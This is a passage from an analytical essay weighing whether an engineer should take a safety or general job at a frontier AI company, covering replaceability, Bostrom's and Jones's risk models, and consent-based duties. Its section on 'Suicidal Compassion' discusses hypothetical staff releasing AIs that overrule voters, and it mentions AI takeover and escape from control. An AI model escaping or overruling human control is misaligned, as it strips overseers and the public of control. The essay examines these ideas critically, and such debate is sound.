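The harm is no easier to estimate, particularly for the general role. An anonymous adviser quoted by 80,000 Hours reasoned that about 6,000 authors attended NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, in 2021, so one more person would increase capabilities research by only 1 part in 6,000. The benefits of safety work are also tiny fractions, so a harm this small can still outweigh them. If a year of the whole field's capabilities research raised the risk by one percentage point, an equal share of that increase would be 1.7 in a million, more than eight times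 the *a* assumed for the safety role. The adviser's conclusion depends on a further belief, that speeding up AI now reduces safety only slightly. 80,000 Hours doesn't reject the argument outright but is wary of it because people could use it to excuse unethical work.

### "Someone else would take the job"

If the company would fill the post anyway, the engineer's marginal effect is the difference between what she would do in it and what her replacement would do. If the replacement would do exactly the same work, both *s* and *a* are zero. People often apply this reasoning only to the harm or only to the benefit. An employee can't consistently excuse the harm on the grounds that someone else would have done it while claiming full credit for the safety research.

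This symmetry doesn't hold if, as Halberstadt claimed, the company would otherwise hire someone equally able who doesn't care about the danger. That person would speed AI up just as much and make it less safe, so taking the job would be good at any level of risk. But the engineer would need some reason to believe that the runner-up for a safety role is indifferent to safety.

80,000 Hours gives two reasons to doubt that people are so easily replaced. An offer is some evidence that the engineer would do the work better than the next candidate, and so would do more harm if the work is harmful. High salaries and rapid hiring also suggest that companies are short of talent, so an extra worker probably increases the amount of work done. In *What is the expected value of working on AI safety?* (2026), a student assumed that 30 per cent of a new researcher's contribution would not have happened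 otherwise. The student called this a judgment call, and later warned that other numbers in the post were probably wrong. The post supported the assumption with evidence that applications to a training programme for safety researchers had grown faster than the number of working researchers. That could mean that good researchers are scarce, but it might equally mean that each applicant is easier to replace.

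Comparing the engineer with her replacement also leaves out what the replacement would do if she took the job. Todd (2012), in *Which ethical careers make a difference?*, calls this the "Iteration Effect". A career choice sets off a chain of replacements, and its consequences include every step. Suppose the engineer would do 10 units of useful work in the safety role, the runner-up would do 9, and she would leave the field if she declined. By the simple comparison, her acceptance adds 1 unit. But if the runner-up then does 8 units at a non-profit in a post that would otherwise have stayed empty, her acceptance adds 9 units. If he takes a capabilities job instead, her acceptance may do more harm than good.

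80,000 Hours concludes that replaceability is usually too hard to model to be an important factor. This seems right about long chains of people replacing one another in jobs, but the engineer can still learn something about what would happen to her own post by asking how long it has been vacant, and whether the company would leave it empty or drop the project if she declined. Even if a replacement would have had the same effect, she could still be complicit in the harm. 80,000 Hours sees a strong common-sense case against doing harmful work that someone else would have done anyway.

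### Working for a company that does harm

Carlsmith's rule of thumb, that staff multiply whatever their employer does, implies that someone who joins a harmful company should expect to do harm. This seems close to a decisive reason against taking the general role, because someone who improves the company's products or raises money for it helps it do more of everything. 80,000 Hours thinks that most jobs at frontier companies mainly boost the company and speed up AI, and advises people to avoid them unless they have great confidence in the company's leadership.

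The inference is weaker when a job differs from the company's average job. Suppose a company with 1,000 staff raises the risk of catastrophe by 1 in 10,000. That averages 1 in 10 million for each employee, but 950 of them could together raise the risk by 1.2 in 10,000 while a safety team of 50 lowers it by 0.2 in 10,000. Each member of the team would then lower the risk by 4 in 10 million on average. The team's figure would have to include the risk from any extra business that its work made possible, which is where such an estimate is most likely to go wrong.

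Carlsmith thinks work of this kind can outweigh the presumption, but he says each person has to examine the particular case and adjust for bias, uncertainty and long-standing rules of thumb. He relies on a fairly strong intuition that some people he knows, including Hubinger, are right to do safety work at AI companies, rather than carrying out such a calculation. An intuition about people one knows and may soon work with is weak evidence, but he claims only that a company's harmfulness doesn't rule out every job there.

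80,000 Hours guesses that protecting powerful AI systems from theft is beneficial however irresponsible the company is, but that the same isn't true of working in its communications department. The engineer could likewise ask whether the safety role would still be worth doing if the company were as bad as its harshest critics believe. If the role's value depends on managers acting on her findings when that is expensive, her view of the company matters much more than Carlsmith's conclusion suggests.

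### Choosing for everyone who reasons alike

Many other people have evidence and offers similar to the engineer's, and if they think as she does, they will probably decide as she does. Some decision theorists conclude that she should choose as though she were setting a policy for all of them, even though her choice doesn't cause theirs.

The answer can change when many people make the same choice. Suppose 1,000 engineers each calculate that, at a 20 per cent risk of catastrophe, taking the safety role would lower the probability by 0.4 in 10 million. If they all join, they will duplicate some of one another's research. Suppose this halves the average value of *s* and leaves *a* unchanged. Each engineer then adds 0.6 in 10 million to the risk on average, and together they raise it by 0.6 in 10,000. An engineer could discover this problem by correctly predicting how many others will join, without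 any unusual decision theory. The rule "join if your estimate of *s* is high enough" has a related problem, because the people who join will tend to be those who overestimated *s*.

Policy reasoning differs more from reasoning about one person's choice when many people could achieve by refusing together what none could achieve alone. One refusal won't stop a company, but if everyone worried about catastrophe refused, some projects might slow down or lose credibility, or they might carry on with only unworried staff. The effect of the policy depends on which of these would happen, so it can't be calculated by multiplying one person's marginal effect by the number of people.

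The same reasoning applies to companies. The AI race may be a prisoner's dilemma, in which each company does better by racing, whatever the others do, but all would be better off if all stopped. If the companies reasoned alike, one that stopped could expect the others to stop too, so each should stop. Carlsmith replies that some companies and would-be entrants have stated beliefs and intentions that suggest they would go ahead regardless. Their decisions aren't correlated with Anthropic's in the relevant way, so Anthropic can't expect them to stop if it does.

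That is a good reply to the claim that Anthropic must stop unilaterally, but it doesn't rule out other policies. A company could commit itself to stopping if its rivals did, and Carlsmith thinks that Anthropic should be ready to join the right kind of collective effort. If the uncooperative racers were years behind, the leaders could also gain time by slowing down together. The engineer, similarly, needs to know how many of the people who would otherwise fill these jobs share her worries. If few do, a policy of refusal mostly changes who does the work.

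### When safety work raises the risk

So far the model has treated safety research as useful work with some harmful side effects. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024) argue in *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?* that making AI safer could itself make the eventual harm worse. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall and who, at four feet, asks for chalk to improve her grip. It would be kinder to refuse, because the chalk would let her climb higher without preventing the fall, which would then probably kill her instead of breaking a few bones.

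Their argument about AI has four premises:

- A safety failure will certainly occur.
- The more powerful AI is expected to be when it first fails, the worse the expected result.
- Safety measures raise the level of power that AI is expected to have reached by then.
- If doing something is expected to make matters worse, one shouldn't do it.

"Failure" here means an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths, which is far less than a catastrophe, meaning extinction or permanent loss of control. This lower threshold makes the first premise easier to accept, but it doesn't follow that the first failure will end humanity's control over its future.

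An optimist might reject the first premise because safety can improve faster than danger grows. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne answer that safety depends on fallible people and devices, and that it gets harder to improve as it nears perfection. Causing harm takes less precision, just as hitting a dartboard anywhere is easier than hitting the centre of the bullseye. Even if safety and danger were evenly matched on average, a temporary lapse could be disastrous once AI was powerful enough. These are reasons to doubt that safety will ever be perfect, but if failure is less than certain, refusing the chalk is no longer obviously right, because a measure that makes failure worse might also make it much less likely.

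The philosophers acknowledge a weakness in the second premise. Suppose someone fixes handles to the rock face instead of offering chalk. The climber gets higher, but she can grab a handle as she falls, so the expected injury may be less severe. They accept that adding handles could be a great idea. Much safety research is meant to be more like the handles than the chalk. For example, a reliable way to detect and shut down a misbehaving system might encourage a company to build stronger systems, but also limit the damage when one fails.

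Comparing only the first failures can also mislead. In another of their examples, a terrorist plans to blow up a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000, then a city of 400,000, and a rescuer can save only the village. If the rescuer does so, the first successful attack kills 30,000 people instead of 2,000, but total deaths fall from 432,000 to 430,000. They agree that the rescuer should save the village, but say the AI case is less clear because nobody can be certain that the later disasters will happen anyway. An early accident might prompt precautions that prevent a later one. Safety work might also attract investment and make the final disaster happen sooner.

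A reader on the forum LessWrong, responding to the paper's abstract, objected that the main safety measure people now argue for is pausing or halting AI development. Arguing for a pause is more like persuading the climber to come down than handing her chalk. The paper's argument still applies to safety work that helps companies continue, so it counts more against the engineer's safety role than against campaigning for a treaty from outside.

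Preventing accidents might also backfire by making a ban on dangerous research less likely, since a serious accident could frighten the public into supporting one. This argument comes from Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, who devised the four survival stories. In *Automation and Its Discontents*, Sterri and Skjelbred doubt that it is permissible to let people come to serious harm for such an uncertain benefit. They also doubt that an accident would lead to a ban in time. Companies could dismiss a small accident as a fixable glitch, a very large one might come too late, and a dangerous AI might behave well until it was too powerful to stop.

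Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne reply that they never proposed causing or allowing accidents. They want people to be ready to press for a ban when one occurs. On that reading, the engineer could use the safety role to try to prevent accidents and still support a ban after one. She would have to find out whether the company would let her speak publicly about what went wrong.

The word "safety" in a job title is therefore poor evidence that *s* outweighs *a*, though none of this shows that safety work usually backfires. A commenter on the student's estimate believes that much past safety research did harm by making AI easier to sell. The commenter suggested that anyone considering the field should first be able to explain why earlier safety work did harm and how theirs will avoid it.

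## How much risk is acceptable if only outcomes count

The importance of a small change in the probability of catastrophe depends on what is at stake. Only an act's results matter under two of the engineer's four moral views, the long-run view and the present-people view. Someone who holds either view should accept some risk of disaster if the expected benefits are large enough, but the amount of risk that is acceptable differs greatly between the two.

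### Counting expected deaths

In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2025) asks how large a chance of killing everyone would be acceptable when a company releases a new AI model. If the chance is one in a million, then with 8 billion people alive, the expected number of deaths is 8,000. Almost certainly nobody would die, but Häggström still thinks 8,000 is "an awful lot of corpses to build a single technical product on".

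The total is far larger if future people count. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has estimated that 10¹⁶ people could live on Earth in the future, on assumptions that Häggström calls conservative. A one-in-a-million chance of losing them all is an expected loss of 10 billion lives, more than the number of people alive today.

Häggström takes such calculations seriously but doesn't treat them as decisive, because multiplying a tiny probability by an enormous loss can lead to absurd results. Some of Bostrom's estimates, which assume that humanity settles other galaxies or lives on as computer simulations, are so large that even a 10⁻³⁰ chance of catastrophe implies trillions of expected deaths. Taken literally, they would make even crossing a street hard to justify. Häggström now also considers future generations an "impractical detour" in arguments about AI, because people alive today are already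 in danger.

Someone who holds the long-run view must count future generations, and this changes how she should weigh delay. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) gives a figure of about 170,000 deaths a day, which comes to 62 million a year. If superintelligence would have saved all of these people, and each counts as one life against the 10¹⁶ still to come, a year's delay loses about 6 billionths of what is at stake. The delay is then worthwhile if it lowers the risk of extinction by more than 6 in a billion. If ten years of safety research cut the risk from 20 per cent to 19, the expected gain would be more than 100,000 times the loss from ten years of deaths.

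This is a case for delaying superintelligence, not for never building it. If a future with superintelligence would be ten times as good as one without it, an 80 per cent chance of the better future is worth eight times as much as being certain of the worse one. But waiting until the risk was lower would be better still. On the long-run view, almost no *avoidable* risk of extinction is acceptable, although a large risk might be if the only alternative were giving up the technology for ever.

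### Surgery for a fatal condition

Bostrom compares building AI to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. He thinks this comparison is better than Russian roulette, which people who want to halt AI often use. Everyone alive is going to die, mostly within a few decades, and superintelligence might cure the diseases of old age. His paper works out what follows from the present-people view, which holds that only the interests of existing people count.

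In his simplest model, the average person has 40 years left without superintelligence and 1,400 with it. The first figure is roughly a global life expectancy of 73 minus a median age of a little over 30. The second assumes that medicine could hold everyone's chance of dying at the level of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07 per cent a year, and 1 divided by 0.0007 is a little over 1,400. If launching superintelligence has a probability *x* of killing everyone at once, it raises life expectancy when

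(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any *x* below about 97 per cent. The arithmetic is right, and the result isn't sensitive to the rounding. At the engineer's 20 per cent, launching gives an expected 1,120 years against 40. Bostrom's *x* covers only extinction, though, while her estimate also includes a permanent loss of human control that leaves people alive.

The result depends much more on how long people would live after a success. If they lived another 60 years, only 20 more than they would without superintelligence, the break-even risk would be 33 per cent. But even a one-in-ten chance of living 1,400 years, with no gain otherwise, would raise it to 77 per cent.

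Bostrom notes that *x* could stand for the expected fraction of people who die, instead of the chance that everyone does. Adding up years in this way would then count deliberately killing 97 per cent of humanity so that the rest could live for 1,400 years as a slight improvement, since the average would rise from 40 years to 42. Most people who find the surgery comparison appealing would presumably reject that trade.

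### How long to wait

The choice between launching now and never launching leaves out the most obvious alternative, which is to launch later, when it is safer. Bostrom's next model includes it. Let *m*₀ be the yearly death rate before superintelligence, *m*₁ the rate after a successful launch, and *r* the yearly rate at which safety work shrinks the risk. Waiting stops being worthwhile once the risk has fallen to

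*p** = (*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *r*).

With Bostrom's death rates of 1 in 40 and 1 in 1,400, and safety work that removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, *p** is about 19 per cent. At that level, another year of research would lower the chance of disaster by about 2 percentage points. But 2.5 per cent of people would die during that year, and a launch would have saved about four-fifths of them, so waiting would also lose about 2 per cent of people.

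Bostrom then adds three refinements. Discounting gives less weight to years further in the future. A quality adjustment counts a year after superintelligence as two years now. Diminishing value means an extra decade is worth less to someone who already expects to live for centuries. The table shows the results of his formulas for the engineer's working estimate and the two extremes she wants to test, with safety still improving by 10 per cent a year. Each row keeps the assumptions of the rows above it.

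| Model | 1% risk now | 20% risk now | 90% risk now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life only | launch now | wait 0.7 years | wait 15 years |
| With 3% yearly discounting | launch now | wait 2.6 years | wait 17 years |
| With life twice as good afterwards | launch now | launch now | wait 12 years |
| With diminishing value of extra years | launch now | wait 1.1 years | wait 14 years |

As safety research speeds up, the best delay first lengthens and then shortens. In the first model, with a 20 per cent risk, launching at once is best if research removes only 1 per cent of the remaining risk each year, because waiting achieves little. If research removes half the remaining risk each year, the best delay is about 2.6 years. If it removes nine-tenths, the best delay falls to 1.3 years, because the work is soon done.

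These models assume a constant death rate of 1 in 40 a year, a simplification that greatly affects the results. This rate gives the right average lifespan, but it implies 200 million deaths in the first year, about three times the 62 million implied by Bostrom's own daily figure. Because most people alive today are still young, fewer would die during a delay of a few years than his model assumes. Using the actual death rate of about 0.8 per cent lowers *p** to about 6 per cent and raises the best delay at a 20 per cent risk from 0.7 years to about 11. The death rate would climb as today's population aged. If it had reached 1 per cent by the time of the launch, the best delay would be about 9 years, which is still short compared with a permanent ban.

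The same formula shows why the long-run view favours waiting longer. On that view, humanity's survival matters most, so the relevant rate is the yearly chance that something other than AI destroys humanity. Suppose that chance is 0.1 per cent, and that superintelligence would remove it. Then *p** is just under 1 per cent. If the risk from AI starts at 20 per cent and safety improves at 10 per cent a year, humanity should wait 29 years for the risk to fall to that level. Someone who cares only about the people alive now has more reason to hurry, because a person's yearly chance of dying is much higher than humanity's yearly chance of extinction.

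Bostrom expects safety research to progress rapidly once a finished system exists, because researchers can then test that system instead of its weaker predecessors. He expects diminishing returns after that. A pause should therefore do the most good after companies can build superintelligence but before they deploy it widely. In most of his scenarios, the best pause lasts months or a few years. He summarises the strategy as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". This approach relies on someone being able and willing to stop at the last moment, which seems doubtful when several companies are racing and any lead lasts only months.

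The best launch date also varies from person to person. Someone who is old, ill or miserable has less to lose from a failed launch and less time to wait for a safer one. Bostrom argues that giving priority to the worst off would therefore favour an earlier launch. A person who thinks that seventy good years are enough should draw the opposite conclusion, because an early launch mainly endangers young people who haven't yet had them. Bostrom rejects this "full cup" view, arguing that life seems complete in old age today largely because old age is so often painful and lonely. Better medicine without superintelligence would also favour waiting. If the rate of age-related decline were about to fall by 90 per cent within five years, people who waited fifty years would decline about as much as they would in ten years at today's rate.

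### What the present-people calculation leaves out

Bostrom says his analysis doesn't on its own support any particular policy. He leaves the interests of future generations for later work. He has also said he wouldn't endorse the present-people view all things considered, though it might deserve a place in a moral parliament, where delegates for different moral views bargain over a decision. He lists many ways a badly designed pause could backfire, for example by moving the work to less scrupulous developers or to the military.

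In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström calls the caveat a "deniability clause" that lets Bostrom publish an argument for haste and then disown its conclusion. He objects that Bostrom chose to study existing people first, when a disaster might come before he considers everyone else. He also complains that Bostrom doesn't discuss whether people would have to consent, and fears that policymakers will use Bostrom's paper as a guide.

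These are mostly criticisms of Bostrom's priorities, and a calculation can be correct even if publishing it was unwise. Häggström's point about preferences is a stronger objection to the argument. Existing people care about more than how long and how well they live. Many want humanity to continue after they die, and would be appalled to hear that they should risk everyone's life for a chance to live to a thousand. Bostrom does consider people's concern for others, but only for others who are alive now. He thinks that concern for grandchildren, which favours waiting, roughly cancels concern for grandparents, which favours speed. No similar concern offsets the wish for there to be people in the year 3000.

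Even a moderate wish to benefit later generations changes how much risk is acceptable. Suppose people were willing to give up a tenth of their own life expectancy for this. In Bostrom's first model, with a risk that starts at 20 per cent and falls by a tenth each year, they could then wait almost 11 years instead of 0.7, by which time the risk would be about 6 per cent.

The present-people view has two versions. If the engineer thinks only the length and quality of existing lives matter, Bostrom's models apply fairly directly. If she thinks existing people's hopes for the future matter too, her view is somewhat closer to the long-run view, though she still needn't count each possible future person equally.

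### Growth against extinction

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the economist Charles Jones (2023) starts by weighing the risk of extinction against higher income instead of longer lives. In his first model, AI raises economic growth to 10 per cent a year, but each year of using it carries a 1 per cent chance of extinction. Americans value a year of life at roughly six times what they consume in a year. The expected loss from another year of AI therefore equals 6 per cent of a year's consumption (1 per cent of six years' worth), while the gain is 10 per cent, so using it looks worthwhile. But as people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and staying alive matters more, so they should stop using AI once a year of life is worth ten times their yearly consumption.

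How soon that happens depends on how quickly the value of extra money declines, which economists describe with a number, γ. When γ is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing, however rich someone already is. It is then best to run the AI for 40 years, until people consume 55 times as much, at a total extinction risk of about one in three. When γ is 2, there is a ceiling on how good consumption can make a life. It is then best to stop after four and a half years, when people are 57 per cent richer and the total risk is about 4 per cent. If the yearly risk is 2 per cent instead of 1, the cost of the first year is already 12 per cent, so society should not use the AI at all.

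Jones's second model replaces the yearly risk of extinction with a single risk at the start, and the table gives the highest such risk that would be worth taking. Without AI, consumption grows by 2 per cent a year and people live for 100 years on average. The last column adds medical progress that halves the death rate, which raises the average lifespan to 200 years.

| γ | 10% growth | Unlimited consumption at once | 10% growth and half the death rate |
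|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

Unless γ is close to 1, even unlimited wealth justifies very little risk. Longer life can justify more, because the gain and the possible loss are both years of living, and its value isn't capped as the value of consumption is. With Jones's discount rate, halving the death rate would justify a 25 per cent risk even without extra growth. This difference explains most of the gap between his cautious results and Bostrom's. An engineer who expects AI to make people rich should tolerate only a few per cent risk, but one who expects it to greatly extend their lives could accept much more.

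Jones also asks what happens when future years count almost as much as present ones. If AI brings only wealth, the acceptable risk falls towards zero, as the arithmetic with 10¹⁶ lives would suggest. But if AI also halves the death rate, the acceptable risk rises above 90 per cent in his example, because future generations would live longer too. If the same number of people are born each year for ever and AI doubles how long they live, the world will have twice as much life in it. A 50 per cent chance of that world has the same expected value as the certainty of the present one.

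This result counts against the claim that the long-run view is cautious less than it seems to, because Jones compares using AI now with never using it. He acknowledges that he leaves out the option of waiting until the risk is lower. Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, extended the model to include pauses, and corrected code that he released in August 2025 shows that some pause is best under certain assumptions. Jones also treats a 10 per cent chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of a tenth of the population, since each person's chance of dying is the same. He points out that many people think extinction is worse. Adopting that view would lower his limits on acceptable risk.

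### A budget of 2 per cent

Some people name a limit. In *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who was then working on safety at OpenAI, defined his "Faust parameter" as the probability of existential catastrophe he would accept in exchange for learning the answers to humanity's greatest questions. He said it "might be as high as 0.02".

Häggström describes the parameter a little differently, as the extinction risk below which Aaronson sees no good enough reason to halt AI development. People have also confused it with a forecast. Aaronson separately estimated a chance of about 2 per cent that the race to build generative AI plays a central part in human extinction, and thought it at least as likely to play a central part in saving humanity. The parameter happens to be the same number, but it is the level of risk he thinks would be worth taking.

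Häggström points out that the limit is open to misuse. If a 2 per cent risk is acceptable for one new model, it is presumably acceptable for the next one and for every rival company's models. If each release carried an independent 2 per cent risk, the chance of surviving *n* releases would be 0.98ⁿ. Extinction would become more likely than survival at the 35th release, when the chance of survival would fall to 49.3 per cent. To keep the total risk over 35 releases at 2 per cent, each could carry a risk of only about 0.06 per cent, or 1 in 1,700.

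The calculation assumes that the risks are independent, and they may not be. Suppose there is a 2 per cent chance that present methods produce deadly systems, and that if they do, the first release is fatal. Surviving that release would be strong evidence that the later ones were safe, and the total risk would stay at 2 per cent. But later models will be more capable, so a series of harmless releases is only weak evidence that a much stronger one would be safe. Either way, Häggström is right that anyone who sets a limit has to say what it covers. Aaronson's original bargain seems to be a single exchange, in which case the 2 per cent limit applies to the whole enterprise, with all companies combined.

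Häggström says only that the acceptable limit is far above 10⁻³⁰ and far below the present risk, which he puts in double-digit percentages. He thinks AI developers should have to show that a system is safe before releasing it. The engineer's estimate of 20 per cent is ten times Aaronson's limit and well below Bostrom's simplest one.

### Would it matter if AI replaced people?

Every calculation so far has counted human extinction as a loss. AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion* (2026), a guest commentary from September, warns that some people at AI companies might not. It criticizes total utilitarianism, the theory that the best outcome is the one with the largest sum of wellbeing, whoever enjoys it. If AI systems could be conscious and happier than people while using fewer resources, a universe full of them might contain more wellbeing than one with humans in it. The commentary argues that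 utilitarians who influence AI development might therefore risk human extinction to create such a universe.

The theory does have this implication if its assumptions about AI are true. A strict total utilitarian who had to choose between humanity and a much larger population of much happier AIs would have to choose the AIs. The long-run view, which counts everyone who will ever live, has the same implication if "everyone" includes machines. The engineer would then have to make separate estimates for extinction followed by a flourishing AI civilisation and extinction followed by nothing.

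The evidence about people at AI companies is much weaker. AI Frontiers cites an estimate by Andrew Critch, a researcher at Berkeley, that about 10 per cent of AI professionals are comfortable with human extinction because they think AI will be morally superior, and that another 5 per cent think humanity should give way to whatever is fitter. These are one person's estimates, and "morally superior" need not mean happier. The commentary also describes personal ties between Anthropic's leaders and founders of effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible and draws on utilitarian ideas, but such ties are poor evidence of what anyone would do.

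The quotations are more relevant, but they do not establish the charge either. Carl Shulman and Bostrom have written that total wellbeing would eventually be much greater in a world populated by digital minds, and discussed a compromise in which those minds receive 99.99 per cent of resources and humans 0.01 per cent. AI Frontiers compares the human share to a terrarium, though 0.01 per cent of the stars in the Milky Way is at least ten million. The commentary also quotes Tom Davidson, of the research group Forethought, as writing that a human takeover might be worse than an AI takeover, but acknowledges that he was comparing AI with a single human ruler, not with democracy.

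The rest is conjecture about what utilitarians would do if they had to choose between guaranteeing human survival and maximizing wellbeing. AI Frontiers describes a scenario in which voters decide to keep humans in control and utilitarian employees respond by releasing AIs that can overrule them. It acknowledges that perhaps none of the people it names would endorse extinction. The commentary gives no evidence that anyone has planned such a release.

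A utilitarian can give a good reply without abandoning the theory. Nobody knows whether AI systems can feel anything, and replacing humanity with machines that feel nothing would destroy everything of value. Reserving 0.01 per cent of resources for people sacrifices almost no value, and is worth doing if it raises the chance that the future contains any wellbeing by even about one part in ten thousand. Waiting also loses little value on the long-run view, so a utilitarian has no reason to hurry towards an irreversible replacement before she understands what she is creating. An AI that escapes human control might also fill the universe with something that no moral theory values.

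However, this reply depends on doubt. Someone who was certain that the machines were blissful and that humans stood in their way would need some other moral view to object. AI Frontiers argues more convincingly that a handful of people should not settle this for everyone else. The engineer could reasonably ask a prospective employer what it would do if its staff came to believe that AI deserved to take over, even if she thinks few of them believe it now.

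### From whether to build to whether to join

The limits in this debate, from Jones's 1.9 per cent to Bostrom's 97, all concern whether to launch superintelligence, which isn't the engineer's decision. To use them, she has to combine them with her marginal effect. She also has to consider timing. Speeding up AI has so far counted only as a way of raising the risk, but on the present-people view it is also a benefit. If we make the pessimistic assumption that her research in the safety role achieves almost nothing, then at a 20 per cent risk the role raises the probability of catastrophe by about 1.6 in 10 million. If catastrophe means that everyone dies, this amounts to about 1,300 expected deaths among people alive today.

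Suppose that her work also brings superintelligence forward, and that a successful launch would end the 170,000 deaths a day. With an 80 per cent chance of success, each minute gained saves about 94 lives in expectation, so a quarter of an hour would more than make up for the added risk. One person could plausibly contribute that much. If she were one of 6,000 equally productive researchers, a year of her work would bring the launch forward by about an hour and a half. But if 10¹⁶ future people count as well, the same increase in risk means an expected loss of about 1.6 billion lives, and she would have to bring the launch forward by more than 30 years to make up for it. So even if only outcomes count, whether she should take the job depends on whether future people are included.

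These figures overstate the benefit of speed, because new treatments would take years to reach everyone. They still give her a way to judge the general role on the present-people view. Bringing a successful launch forward by a year would save at most about 50 million expected lives, or 0.6 per cent of the people alive. If a year of faster progress adds more than about 0.6 percentage points to the risk of extinction, then helping to speed AI up would lose more present lives in expectation than it saves. So even when Bostrom's models favour an early launch, they don't necessarily favour every job that would bring it forward.

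None of these calculations accounts for the outside role or for whether the people whose lives are at stake have agreed to the risk.

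## Duties that may forbid taking part whatever the outcome

Häggström imagines a taxi carrying a family of three towards a bridge that has begun to lift. The driver asks them whether he should try to jump the gap. This would save five minutes but carry a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone in the car. Häggström thinks any sane passenger would say no. He also points out that the driver at least asks, whereas AI companies have asked almost none of the 8 billion people whose lives they may be risking.

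On the engineer's duty view, this could be a reason to refuse a job even if taking it would make catastrophe slightly less likely. The argument has four premises:

- Developing frontier AI imposes a serious risk of death on everyone.
- The people at risk have not consented to it.
- It is wrong to impose a serious risk of death on people who have not consented.
- It is wrong to contribute knowingly to a wrong.

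Together they imply that it is wrong to take a job that involves knowingly contributing to frontier AI development. None of them depends on what would happen if the engineer declined, so the conclusion holds even if someone else would do the same work.

### Does a company impose the risk?

The engineer's 20 per cent estimate covers both extinction and a permanent loss of human control. If extinction accounts for only half of it, the risk that everyone dies is 10 per cent, which is still serious.

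It is less clear that any one company imposes this risk, since its rivals would carry on without it. A defender could also use Bostrom's comparison of AI development to risky surgery on a dying patient. But a surgeon can normally operate without consent only if the patient is unable to answer, and most of humanity is able to answer.

Suppose two firms are testing explosives under a town. A third firm starts its own tests because it is more careful and hopes to take business from the others. The total danger might fall, but the third firm would still be exposing the residents to danger from its own explosives. If the duty not to endanger people holds whatever the outcome, the other firms' recklessness doesn't permit the third firm to do this. A company that trains frontier models seems to be in much the same position, even if the world is safer with it than without it.

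### What would count as consent

People who pay for a chatbot have agreed to its terms of use, but that does not mean they have agreed to a risk of extinction. Many other people have never used a chatbot.

The people put at risk might agree to it if someone asked them. In *If No One Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Decker believes that everyone now alive would accept some risk of death in exchange for immortality, since people already risk death every day for lesser pleasures. But those everyday risks are tiny, and someone who would accept a one-in-a-thousand chance of death might refuse a one-in-five chance. Expecting people to say yes is also a reason to ask them.

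Another problem with appealing to hypothetical consent is that people would not all adopt the same rule for dealing with risk, as Hansson (2004) points out in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*. If a philosopher imagines everyone agreeing because they all follow the same rule, any justification comes from the rule, and the agreement adds nothing.

Requiring everyone's actual consent would be far too strict. Anyone could then forbid a neighbour from driving through town or heating a house with coal, since both slightly endanger other people. Hansson says the result would be "a society of stalemates". Häggström accepts that giving every person a veto would rule out any project that affects many people. He instead proposes "democratically legitimate collective consent", which would require elections with AI risk as a central issue and voters who were well informed about it. When he wrote in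 August 2025, he thought neither condition was met.

Collective consent is weaker than the consent a patient gives a surgeon. American voters could speak for only about 4 per cent of humanity, and a majority's approval doesn't obviously justify exposing an unwilling minority to a 20 per cent chance of death. Approval in a national vote would still be a better basis for going ahead than a decision by a few companies. The engineer can't obtain that approval herself, but she can find out whether her prospective employer would support a vote and accept the result.

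So the second premise is true in any ordinary sense of "consent". It is also true of every road and power station, so the argument depends heavily on the third premise.

### How large a risk has to be

Decker argues that nobody can easily oppose advanced AI on grounds of duty without hypocrisy, since people who drive to work might run someone over and people who talk to their friends might give them flu. Hansson also uses the driving example, but concludes that theories of rights and duties need a better account of risk.

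The obvious fix is to add a threshold, so that the duty applies only when the probability of death is high enough. People may then drive, but they may not take a one-in-five chance of killing everyone. Whether the duty applies now depends on the risk estimate, so someone who puts the danger at one in a billion could accept the duty and still take the job.

People who argue about the numbers don't seem to be conceding that only consequences matter, though Decker thinks they are. A judge who asks how fast a car was going is finding out whether the driver broke the law, not weighing the benefits of speeding. Similarly, people can argue about the numbers to find out whether an act is above the threshold. If it is, the duty would forbid it even if its expected benefits were greater than its expected harms.

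It is harder to say how probable a harm must be before risking it violates someone's rights. Robert Nozick observed that a tradition that counts stealing a penny as a rights violation sets no minimum amount of harm, so it has no obvious basis for setting a minimum probability. Hansson agrees that any limit would have to come from outside the tradition. Steigleder writes in *Risk and Rights* that attempts to work out which risks violate people's rights have not got beyond philosophical sketches.

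The engineer may not need an exact threshold. Hansson reports that the most common proposals for the level at which a lethal risk becomes a concern are 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a million, and that proposals above 1 in 10,000 are hard to find. These figures describe what people accept, which may not be what they ought to accept. But a 20 per cent risk is 2,000 times as high as 1 in 10,000, and even a 1 per cent risk is 100 times as high. The duty would therefore apply at all three estimates the engineer is testing, even though an increase from 1 to 90 per cent can reverse a verdict based on outcomes.

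An optimist who puts the risk at one in a million has to allow for being wrong. If there is a 1 per cent chance that the optimist's reasoning contains a serious mistake, and the risk in that case is 10 per cent, the overall risk is about 1 in 1,000. Hansson imagines checking a revolver and concluding that it is empty. He could still reasonably refuse if someone pointed it at his head and asked to pull the trigger. The physicists who built the first atomic bomb were less cautious. Häggström notes that they tested it in July 1945 without having settled whether the explosion would ignite the atmosphere, though they thought this very unlikely.

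The verdict also depends on whether a threshold applies to the whole industry or to one person's work. If her research in the safety role achieved almost nothing, the role would raise each person's chance of dying by at most 1.6 in 10 million, which is below the strictest common threshold. But if 200,000 people each raised the probability of catastrophe by 1 in a million, together they would create a 20 per cent risk, though none of them would have crossed the 1 in 100,000 threshold. The duty view therefore needs an account of why it is wrong to make a small contribution to a dangerous joint project.

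Hansson's own rule has no numerical threshold. He starts from a person's right not to be put at risk by others, and proposes that they may expose her to a risk only as part of "an equitable social system for risk-taking that works to her advantage". He argues that a greater total benefit is not enough to override this right, since that would let one person endanger another for profit. Requiring every risk to benefit the person who bears it would be too strict, because a pedestrian gains nothing from a particular stranger's journey.

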